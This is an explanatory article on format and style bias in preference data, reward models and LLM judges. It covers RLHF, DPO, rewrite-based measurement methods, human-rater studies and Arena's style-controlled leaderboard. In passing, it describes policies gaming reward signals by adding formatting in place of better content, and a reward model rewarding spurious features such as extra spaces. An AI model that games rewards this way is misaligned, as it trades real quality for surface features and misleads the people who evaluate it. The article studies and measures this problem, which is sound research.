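# Format and style bias in preference data and language-model judges

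## When is a preference for formatting a bias?

Format bias is a preference for an answer's layout (lists, headings, bold text, emojis, links, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks) beyond what that layout adds to the answer's value for the reader. Researchers use the term mainly for chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train and rank these models largely on comparisons, in which a person or a program picks the better of two answers to the same question. If these judges tend to favor bullet points regardless of content, a model trained on their choices learns to produce bullet points, and a leaderboard based on their choices ranks models that do so higher.

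The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. People disagree about how much of the preference for formatting is bias, since a list is sometimes the clearer way to write something.

### One answer in two layouts

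Suppose a user asks how to keep cut basil fresh. One answer runs:

> Trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water, and keep the glass on the counter out of direct sun. Don't refrigerate basil, because cold blackens the leaves.

Another runs:

> #### How to keep basil fresh 🌿
> 1. **Trim** the stems.
> 2. **Stand** them in a glass of water.
> 3. **Keep** the glass on the counter out of direct sun.
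>
> #### What to avoid
> - **Don't refrigerate** basil, because cold blackens the leaves.

Chat models write the second kind of answer in markdown, a notation in which hash signs make headings and pairs of asterisks make bold type. Both versions have the same content, meaning what the answer claims, which is three steps and a warning with its reason. Their formatting differs, since the second version has two headings, four list items, four bold phrases and an emoji. Style is broader than format and also includes length, tone and wording. Opening the prose version with "You're wise to ask" would change its style but not its format. Recommending the refrigerator would change the content with almost no effect on style. These categories overlap a little even in this small example, because the headings make the formatted version seven words longer, and one of them, "What to avoid", prepares the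 reader for the sentence beneath it.

### From the comparison to the trained model

A labeller who marks one of these answers as chosen and the other as rejected produces a preference pair. Whether the labeller can record a tie depends on the interface. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that doesn't allow one. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training. So a labeller who found the basil answers equally good, had to choose, and picked the list on a whim leaves the same record as one who found the prose useless. "Chosen" also means only that the labeller preferred the answer to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

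The next step is usually a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To get from labels to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The score is $r$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1 ($e$ is the base of natural logarithms). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of half a point gives 62%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The formula uses only each answer's total score, so if formatted basil answers win 62% of the time, we can't tell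 from the labels whether their half-point lead comes from the clearer steps, the bold type or the seven extra words.

The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and penalizes the policy for diverging from its original version.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Under the drift penalty, the best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives the score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry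 uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and the policy can take the reward model's place in the formula. The result is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\bigl(s_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - s_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\bigr), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

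The sum runs over the $N$ preference pairs in the data. In pair $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the chosen answer and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. The policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the frozen starting model gives it probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and $s_\theta$ is the score computed from the two. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, more strongly where the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are word pieces and symbols. The asterisks and the leaf emoji are also tokens, so when the list is the chosen answer, the upward push applies to them too.

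An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare answers, can replace people at either end of this chain. It can label the pairs, and after training it can rank finished models by the share of comparisons they win. For this reason, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) groups reward models and LLM judges together as "preference models". Cost is one reason to replace people. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

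Preference training can change a model's writing style considerably. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from the Tülu 3 family of open models. Before preference training, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it wrote a numbered list with bold labels, followed by sections on applications and challenges that had their own lists. The two answers conveyed similar information, but the second was longer, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length.

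### Three standards

The simplest standard for an unbiased judge is that layout should not change its verdict when the content is identical. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers with bold text, lists or emojis, removed only that feature, and expected an unbiased reward model to favour the original about 50% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paired markdown answers with plain-prose versions and set "tie" as the correct verdict on every pair. Such tests are inexpensive because they don't require human readers, but answers with identical content can still differ in value. A judge can also meet the 50% standard without being indifferent to format. If it prefers lists for every recipe and prose for every essay, it will favour lists 50% of the time over an even mix of the two.

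A second approach compares a model's preferences with those of human readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to make pairs of versions that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. They then computed the skew rate, the share of pairs on which a model prefers the version with more of that feature. An ideal model's skew rate is close to the human rate, whatever that is. They also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model contradicts the human majority. The second measure is needed because a model can match the human skew rate and still disagree with people on individual pairs. If people favour the list on one half of the pairs and the model favours it on the other half, both skew rates are 50%, but the two disagree on every pair.

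Testing a judge for indifference to format and testing it for agreement with readers can give opposite results on the same data. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were far from indifferent, preferring the list version in 89.5% of pairs. Yet the reward models among them contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people mostly preferred the list too. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed both tests, picking markdown on 97% of 30 pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. But those annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely above chance, so their choices are a weak standard for judging the model.

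Whether a preference is a bias also depends on what the readers were doing when they chose. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to users who evaluate them quickly. Zhang and colleagues add that developers want to please real users but in practice consult a small group of labellers. Unlike a user who is cooking, a labeller comparing two recipes doesn't have to follow either one.

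The third standard is whether a feature affects the answer's true quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of the answer does not depend on it when the prompt and every other feature are fixed. For the basil answer, the test is whether bold type makes the answer any better when the steps, warning, length and tone stay the same. This standard is the closest to what "format bias" means, but it is by far the hardest to apply. Nobody observes true quality directly. Preference labels cannot identify it either, because many different reward functions fit the same labels, however many are collected. Holding everything else fixed may also be impossible, because length limits how many bullets or headings an answer can contain.

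### Four hard cases

Numbered steps in a recipe are the easiest case to defend. A cook repeatedly looks away from the page, and the numbers show where to resume. A judge that prefers the numbered version fails the indifference test, but the test seems to be wrong here, since readers very likely prefer the numbers too. Giving both versions to cooks and counting missed steps could show whether the numbers improve quality, but preference labels don't contain that information. Soumik grants that judges may be tracking a real gain in readability on technical answers. This would fit the results by topic, in which the preference for markdown across the five judges was strongest on mathematics, factual questions and code and weakest on creative writing.

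The advantage can reverse when the text is an argument. "Close the bridge in June, because the cracks are spreading and repairs need dry weather" gives a recommendation and the reasons for it. Splitting it into three bullets (close the bridge in June; cracks spreading; repairs need dry weather) keeps the facts but drops the "because". Strictly, the two versions now differ in content and the indifference test should not apply, but anyone who checks only that each fact survives would count them as matched. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that lists can fail to convey arguments that benefit from prose. Readers in a hurry may still pick the bullets, in which case agreement with readers would not indicate higher quality.

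Telling a model not to use bullets does not necessarily make it write a connected argument. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, complains that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, write bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, which discouraged bullets without explaining why.

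Under the quality standard, whether bold text counts as spurious can depend on which features the researcher lists. In the causal version of their definition, Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious if it affects quality only through other features on that list. Putting "Don't refrigerate" in bold helps a skimming reader find the warning sooner. The bold type is spurious if the list includes "ease of finding the main point", since all its benefit comes through that ease, but the same bold type in the same answer, for the same reader, is relevant if the list leaves that feature out. The reader standard also varies, because it depends on who is reading, and someone who reads every line gains little from the bold.

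In a condolence message, content and style can hardly be separated, because the bereaved person already knows that the writer is sorry and nearly all the worth of the message lies in its tone. A good judge would therefore take account of a crying-face emoji at the end, though the emoji may be right between friends who write to each other that way. In the April 2026 version of *System Prompts*, its published record of its instructions, Anthropic tells Claude not to use emojis unless the person asks for them or has just used one. The Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig examined in September allows lists where they help clarity, but rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because it gives them a formal and professional tone. These rules reflect one developer's judgement rather than measured preferences, but they do suggest that a single average rate of emojis or lists across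 all conversations is the wrong target.

### Is style part of what an answer delivers?

A broader objection is that talk of bias treats style as separate from the content that gives an answer its value. Around 2023, critics dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", which RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* defines as changing tone, markdown, lists, hedging and length without adding new capability. Lambert answers that style is intertwined with what the information is. He notes that retellings of familiar stories, such as *Sapiens*, become bestsellers. Meta's Llama 3 chat models scored extremely high on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two answers. He credits this to their manner, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models of the time. If training makes a model more fun to use, Lambert counts that as valuable.

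This is a good argument that style has some value, but a weaker one for bullet points. Lambert attributes Llama 3's appeal partly to its brevity, which doesn't support a preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers. He also criticizes developers who took "chattiness" too far and made large gains on automatic chat benchmarks without proportional gains on Arena, which is harder to game. He quotes the team behind Alibaba's first Qwen models, which found that DPO improved their results in human preference evaluation but worsened them on benchmarks.

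Zhang and colleagues raise a different problem, which exists even if readers really do like lists. In the most popular training methods, the policy learns from scores on its own answers, and adding a list is much easier than improving the content. Suppose people prefer the formatted basil answer 62% of the time, on its merits, so that formatting adds half a point to the score. By the formulas above, with $\beta$ at 0.1 (the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO), the best policy multiplies the odds of the formatted version by $e^5$, or about 148. A starting model that wrote the two versions equally often would end up writing the formatted one 99% of the time, even though people preferred prose in 38% of comparisons. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but it pushes the model towards it even when the judge matches readers' preferences.

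Most experiments on reward models and LLM judges test indifference to format, because paired edits are easy to make. Failing that test shows only that format changes the verdict. Calling it a bias requires human judgements of the same pairs, and those samples are small. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Soumik had two annotators, one of them the author, on 30 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Preference data alone cannot test the quality standard, which requires interventions or a separate record of which answers are good. Where a question has a checkable answer, though, an experimenter can see whether a judge picks a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain right one, which would be a mistake under any theory of style.

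## How can a liking for format be measured apart from content?

Researchers can look for signs of a liking for format in comparisons that people or models have already made, or they can change the format of answers and see whether a judge's verdict changes. Changing the format gives stronger evidence, because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in content as well as format.

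### Counting features in existing data

The easiest method is to count features in the chosen answers and in the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for four preference datasets. In about 50,000 votes by Arena users, for example, chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. They treat such a gap only as a sign of possible bias, since the longer answers may have won by including more of what the user wanted.

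Differences in content can make readers seem to like a format much more than they do. Suppose readers judge only content and prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's 75% of the time. The strong model uses a list in 80% of its answers, the weak one in 20%. In pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer comes from the strong model 94% of the time. The answer with the list therefore wins 72% of these pairs, even though the list didn't affect any reader's choice.

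A regression can adjust for other features that the researcher has counted, and some leaderboards correct their rankings for style this way. But the quality of a response's content can't be counted, so some of the difference in quality will still be mistaken for a liking for lists.

### Removing one feature

A paired edit avoids this problem by comparing an answer with an altered copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues used seven open models to answer prompts from Arena, then made 200 pairs for each of six patterns. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the original to the version with the pattern removed, with a tie counting as half a win. With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference can score about seven points above or below 50% by chance, so a score of 57% is only weak evidence of a preference, while 90% is strong evidence.

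The design measures the effect of removing a pattern from model answers that originally contained it. Adding bullets to an answer originally written in prose may have a different effect, and that effect is more relevant to predicting whether training will push a prose-writing model towards lists. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the two effects separately and find that they can differ substantially.

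A win rate also ignores the size of a preference. A reward model that always adds 0.01 points for bold type will have a 100% win rate for bold. The average difference in reward does measure size, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used it in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* to test Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model. Across 512 varied prompts, versions with a list scored 0.02 points higher on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across 64 requests for how-to guides, they scored 2.30 points higher, which means a 91% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. The average over varied prompts does not show this preference. Each reward model also has its own scale, so Reber and colleagues divide reward differences by the spread of the scores before they compare models.

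### Rewriting the rewrite

Deleting asterisks removes bold type without changing the words, but removing a list requires rewriting it as sentences. Many researchers therefore have a language model make the edit and instruct it to change nothing else, but language models still make some other changes.

Reber and colleagues built a test in which they knew the right answer. They took film reviews, misspelled some of the words in those that began with a vowel, and measured whether the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores, which it presumably doesn't. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o changed the rewrite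 to start with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero.

Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), makes this second comparison for every answer. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that lacks it. The estimated effect $\delta$ for one answer is

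$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - r\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature} \\[4pt] r\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\bigr) - r\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\bigr) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and RATE averages $\delta$ over the dataset. The original answer's own score never enters the formula. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more words, the plain comparison of reviews and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE stayed near zero. The extra rewriting is cheap: two rounds on 25,000 reviews cost them roughly $60.

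Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit and change the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Correcting spelling meets the first condition, because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Reformatting may not, because turning prose into bullets tends to drop linking words and turning bullets into prose tends to add them. These changes would not cancel, and RATE would count them as part of the effect of the list. Reber and colleagues did not test this, since they measured only length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment in real reward models. The effect of length was much smaller under RATE than in a plain comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

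Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make the pairs they showed to models and to people, so both answers in each pair had been through the rewriter. Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different companies and pooled the results, which averages out the quirks of any one rewriter but can't remove a bias that all three share. To save money, they also generally used the original answer as the version without the feature. This is the single-rewrite design that failed the spelling test, though their prompt did tell the rewriters to leave mistakes alone. When two rewriters made the same edit to the same answer, the resulting changes in reward correlated at only about 0.5. The averages may be sound, but the result for any single answer depends heavily on which model rewrote it.

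### Three scores from ten pairs

Once the pairs exist, the verdicts need a summary. The skew rate and the miscalibration rate, which Bharadwaj and colleagues use, have these formulas:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\Delta_i$ is the judge's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The human verdict $h_i$ is 1 if most readers preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. For a judge that only picks a winner, $\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$ is 1 when it picks the version with more of the feature.

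Soumik lets judges declare a tie and computes a signed bias score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers other})$$

The target is the version a biased judge would favour, such as the markdown one. The score runs from −1 to +1, and an indifferent judge scores 0.

In a hypothetical test, each of ten pairs contains a list version and a prose version of the same answer. A panel of readers votes on every pair. An LLM judge compares each pair twice, once when it must pick a winner and once when ties are allowed.

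| Pairs | Readers' majority | Judge must pick | Judge may tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | list | list | list |
| 4, 5 | list | list | tie |
| 6 | list | prose | prose |
| 7, 8 | prose | list | list |
| 9 | prose | list | tie |
| 10 | prose | prose | prose |

When ties are not allowed, the judge chooses the list in eight of the ten pairs, a skew rate of 80%. The readers' skew rate is 60%. The judge disagrees with the readers on pairs 6, 7, 8 and 9, so its miscalibration rate is 40%. This is twice the 20-point gap between the skew rates because the judge chooses prose over the readers' preferred list in pair 6, which offsets one of the three pairs where it chooses the list and the readers prefer prose. With ties allowed, the judge picks the list five times and prose twice, so the signed bias score is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

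Without the option of a tie, the same judge would have scored 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The whole difference comes from pairs 4, 5 and 9, where the judge had at most a faint preference and the forced choice recorded it as a full one. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives the list a win rate of 65%, while the skew formula gives 50% because it counts a tie as a loss for the list. Under that formula, a judge that called every pair a tie would have a skew rate of zero, which would wrongly suggest a strong dislike of lists. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly equal scores, so the way ties are counted mostly affects results for LLM judges.

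If ties count as half a win, the win rate equals $(1 + b)/2$, where $b$ is the signed score, so results can be compared across papers. The highest signed score for style that Soumik reports, +0.76, corresponds to 88% on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use.

### Searching for preferences nobody listed

Paired edits test only the features a researcher has thought of. Several recent methods use a language model to propose features as well.

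Some of these methods describe datasets. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds this difference from a few active features, on average four out of 32. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in word count is held constant.

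One feature found in the Arena data, markdown-style formatting with headings, lists and bold text, was associated with a win rate 19 points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. That dataset's annotators differed most on this feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs, a minority that an average score for the group would hide.

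Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its labels show. If both answers in every pair use bullets, the labels contain no information about bullets, however many people vote. The method finds features that correlate with people's choices, but Movva and colleagues note that these features may not cause the choices. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

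In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. They run the code on every example, test whether the result predicts the label, and repeat the test on held-out data. They then edit the pattern out of the text and check whether a trained classifier's prediction changes. This last step is necessary because classifiers don't always rely on patterns that predict the label. In a dataset of sentence pairs, one pattern raised the odds of a particular label tenfold, but neither of the two classifiers trained on the data relied on it.

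Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the counting stages to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its Focus subset, length and formatting dominated the list of patterns and were associated with the *rejected* answers. In the Factuality subset, markdown headers predicted the label. Length predicted it even in the Ties subset, which was designed to keep labels neutral. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. They describe this as recovering known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model here, so the findings are about the benchmark. The findings suggest that a reward model could gain points on Focus just by giving lower scores to long, formatted answers.

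Wang and colleagues searched directly for features that a reward model favors. A language model looks at answers ranked by reward and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Rewriters add each feature to other answers, and the search keeps the features that raise the reward but that an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors. The language model then proposes variations on those features, and the cycle repeats. Of 17 features that reached the final test, ten had statistically significant effects on both the reward and the judge's preference. The strangest was triple spacing between words, in answers to questions about politics. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. The language model proposed spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces, and the extra spaces raised the reward.

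This search is poorly suited to finding a liking for lists. None of its 17 features came from how-to guides, where the reward model gave lists an extra 2.30 points. One likely reason is that the search keeps only features on which the reward model and the judge disagree, and LLM judges also tend to favor markdown. The search may also miss lists if nearly every how-to answer contains one, because the language model then has few ranked answers without lists for comparison. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases for lists, section headers and openings such as "Sure", the language model was most likely to propose the planted feature if many of the sampled answers had it and many didn't.

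*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two answers, the explainer names behaviours that might account for the gap in reward. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. He and colleagues then train the explainer with DPO, using explanations that passed as chosen examples and those that failed as rejected ones. For one reward model, this training raised the smallest explainer's pass rate on unseen pairs from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training.

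From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they drew six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's own details
- widening the scope of the answer
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

None of these is a format feature. In a separate analysis of the same reward model, they found a preference for explanations broken into ordered steps, but they classed this structure as a real improvement in quality.

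### Flawed edits, answer order and small panels

All of these experiments depend on edits that change only one feature. To illustrate precise uncertainty, He and colleagues add "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the statement "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The addition is a new claim, so a judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to its content. Stripping a list can also make the writing worse by leaving a run-on sentence, which a careful reader would mark down. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate their edits, and most scored nine or ten out of ten for changing only the intended feature. This check is weaker than the scores suggest, because the rater may overlook the same side effects that the rewriters do. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of the edits from their sentence-pair experiments and found that 94 kept the correct label.

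Some edits change length along with format, and either change may affect a judge's choice. To control for length, Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and 25 in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the two that did not favour padding. A judge that picks the longer answer in both sets may favour length, whereas one that does so only in the second set is responding to completeness.

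Answer order matters for any judge that sees two answers at once. In Soumik's original style pairs, the markdown version always came first. A judge that chose the first answer 60% of the time regardless of format would have had a style score of +0.2 on these pairs. He later added mirrored pairs with the order reversed and averaged the results. On pairs of identical answers, the judges' preference for either position was no more than 0.04, so order could explain very little of the style scores. Answer order doesn't affect reward models that score each answer separately.

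Small human panels make the miscalibration rate hard to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three votes on each pair, so a two-to-one split counted the same as a unanimous vote. Suppose 60% of all readers would prefer the list version of some answer. A panel of three would still favor prose 35% of the time, so a judge that always picked the more popular version would appear miscalibrated on 35% of such pairs. A second panel of three would contradict the first on 46% of them. A miscalibration rate therefore needs to be compared with how often one panel of readers contradicts another.

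## Do human raters favour formatted answers, and how far does it move leaderboards?

People who compare ordinary chatbot answers tend to choose the longer and more heavily formatted one. How much they like the format itself is less clear, because the two experiments that tested edited layouts on people gave quite different results. The question matters most on Arena, where users' votes rank the models. Its operators have offered style-adjusted rankings since 2024.

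### Votes on ordinary answers

Zhang and colleagues found a list in 38.8% of the answers that Arena users chose and in 31.7% of those they rejected. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of chosen answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, and exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%. Emojis appeared in 0.73% and 0.62% (roughly 364 answers against 309), a difference of borderline statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people share GPT-4's preference for length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly, but not its preference for emojis and links.

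These shares also set a lower limit on how often the formatted answer wins when only one answer is formatted. If no pair had a list in both answers, the answer with the list would win 38.8 of every 70.5 such pairs, or 55%. Some pairs do have two lists, and excluding them raises the figure. It would be 58% if lists appeared in the two answers independently. For bold text, the lower limit is 63%. Part of this advantage probably comes from stronger models using more formatting, since the counts ignore which model wrote which answer.

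### Edited pairs

Paired edits avoid that problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues took one-sentence questions from Arena, had GPT-4o write a more structured and a less structured version of each answer, and recruited 300 online workers in the United States and Britain to compare them. Each worker picked a version or declared a tie, and had to write a reason. The study's reward models picked the more structured version in about 90% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on about 15%, so the majority must have picked the more structured version in roughly 75% of pairs or more. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human and model rates as equal, which would put the human rate near 90%.

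Soumik asked three volunteers which of two versions they would prefer to read and use. One chose markdown on 63% of the 30 pairs and another on 50%, which gives the average of 57%. The third picked whichever answer came first all 30 times, and Soumik discarded those votes. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown far more often on the same pairs than the first two volunteers did.

The two results differ somewhat less than 57% and 90% appear to, because a majority vote exaggerates individual preferences. If each worker independently chose the list 80% of the time, at least two out of three would choose it on 90% of pairs. Soumik's margin of error extends to 70%, and workers who chose the list 70% of the time would produce a majority for it on 78% of pairs, which is just inside the range that the figures from Bharadwaj and colleagues allow. Still, the most natural reading is that one group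 liked lists a good deal and the other had little preference. The studies differ in almost every respect that could explain this.

| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 one-sentence questions from Arena users | 30, from a set covering mathematics, code, facts, creative writing and following instructions |
| Edit | list structure against less structure, by GPT-4o | full markdown against plain prose, by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
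| Raters | three paid workers per pair | two annotators, one of them the author |
| Task | attend to content and formatting, justify the choice | pick the answer you would prefer to read and use |
| Result | majority for the list on about 75% of pairs or more | 57% of verdicts for markdown |
| Agreement | 81%, where coin tosses would give about 75% | 53%, where coin tosses would give 50% |

The instructions probably raised the first result. They told workers to pay close attention to formatting, and when two answers make the same claims, workers have little else to cite as a reason for their choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Structure predicted people's choices much better in the edited pairs than in the reward models' training data, where people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured.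 The paper's appendix also prints an instruction to remove flattery where the instruction to undo the list structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about what the workers compared.

Human raters tended to prefer the shorter answer in the edited pairs, whereas Arena voters favoured longer ones. GPT-4o was told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, and the majority of raters preferred the longer version on only 33.7% of pairs. Individual workers choosing the longer version 39% of the time would produce that result. The majority also disliked jargon, choosing the more technical version on 20.9% of pairs. Agreement on the length pairs was 72%, no higher than random choices would produce, so the workers leaned towards brevity without agreeing on which answers were too long. One hundred pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that Arena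 users who choose longer answers often do so for the added content.

### Haste, errors and individual taste

Raters may prefer lists because lists are easier to scan, or because raters lack the time to check facts and take a tidy layout as a sign of care. Both explanations are plausible but remain hypotheses, because neither experiment varied reading time or tested comprehension.

Wu and Aji (2023) provide the nearest evidence on unchecked facts. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Raters may have noticed surface faults more readily than false claims, or they may have seen the errors and thought them minor. The finding supports the general idea that presentation can outweigh accuracy, but it is weak evidence about bullet points in particular, because brevity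 and grammar aren't layout.

People also differ, though it's hard to say by how much. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. With the Bradley-Terry model, these personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

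That conclusion is too strong for the data. A user with 25 votes has seen 50 answers from up to 20 models, or two or three answers per model, and a ranking built on so little will look random even if the user's taste is ordinary. When Gârbacea and colleagues instead used Elo ratings, which move a little after each vote, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43. They could also predict a user's ratings better from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts than from the average user, with 35% less error for Elo, but they checked this on only 18 people. Preferring certain models also doesn't mean preferring certain layouts. The best sign that people's layout preferences really differ is still the estimate by Movva and colleagues that 18% of annotators in one dataset preferred paragraphs when most preferred bullets.

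### How Arena's style control works

Arena's ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model with one strength per model in place of one score per answer. The probability that model A beats model B is then $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$, where $\beta$ is a model's strength. In August 2024 the researchers who ran Arena, then part of an organisation called LMSYS, added style to this regression. As they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, they counted four things in every answer: tokens, markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The formula became

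$$p_i = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_{A} - \beta_{B} + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_{ik}\Bigr), \qquad z_{ik} = \operatorname{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k^{A} - f_k^{B}}{f_k^{A} + f_k^{B}}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that A wins vote $i$, and $f_k^A$ and $f_k^B$ are the counts of feature $k$ in the two answers. For length, $z$ before normalising is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Dividing by the total makes the same difference count for more when the answers are short. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

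A single fit finds all the strengths $\beta$ and all the style coefficients $\gamma$ together. It looks for the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible:

$$(\hat\beta, \hat\gamma) = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[Y_i \log p_i + (1 - Y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\Bigr]$$

with $Y_i$ equal to 1 if A won vote $i$ and 0 if B did. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by $\hat\beta$ alone. In effect, it estimates how often each model would win if the two answers always had the same length and the same amount of markdown.

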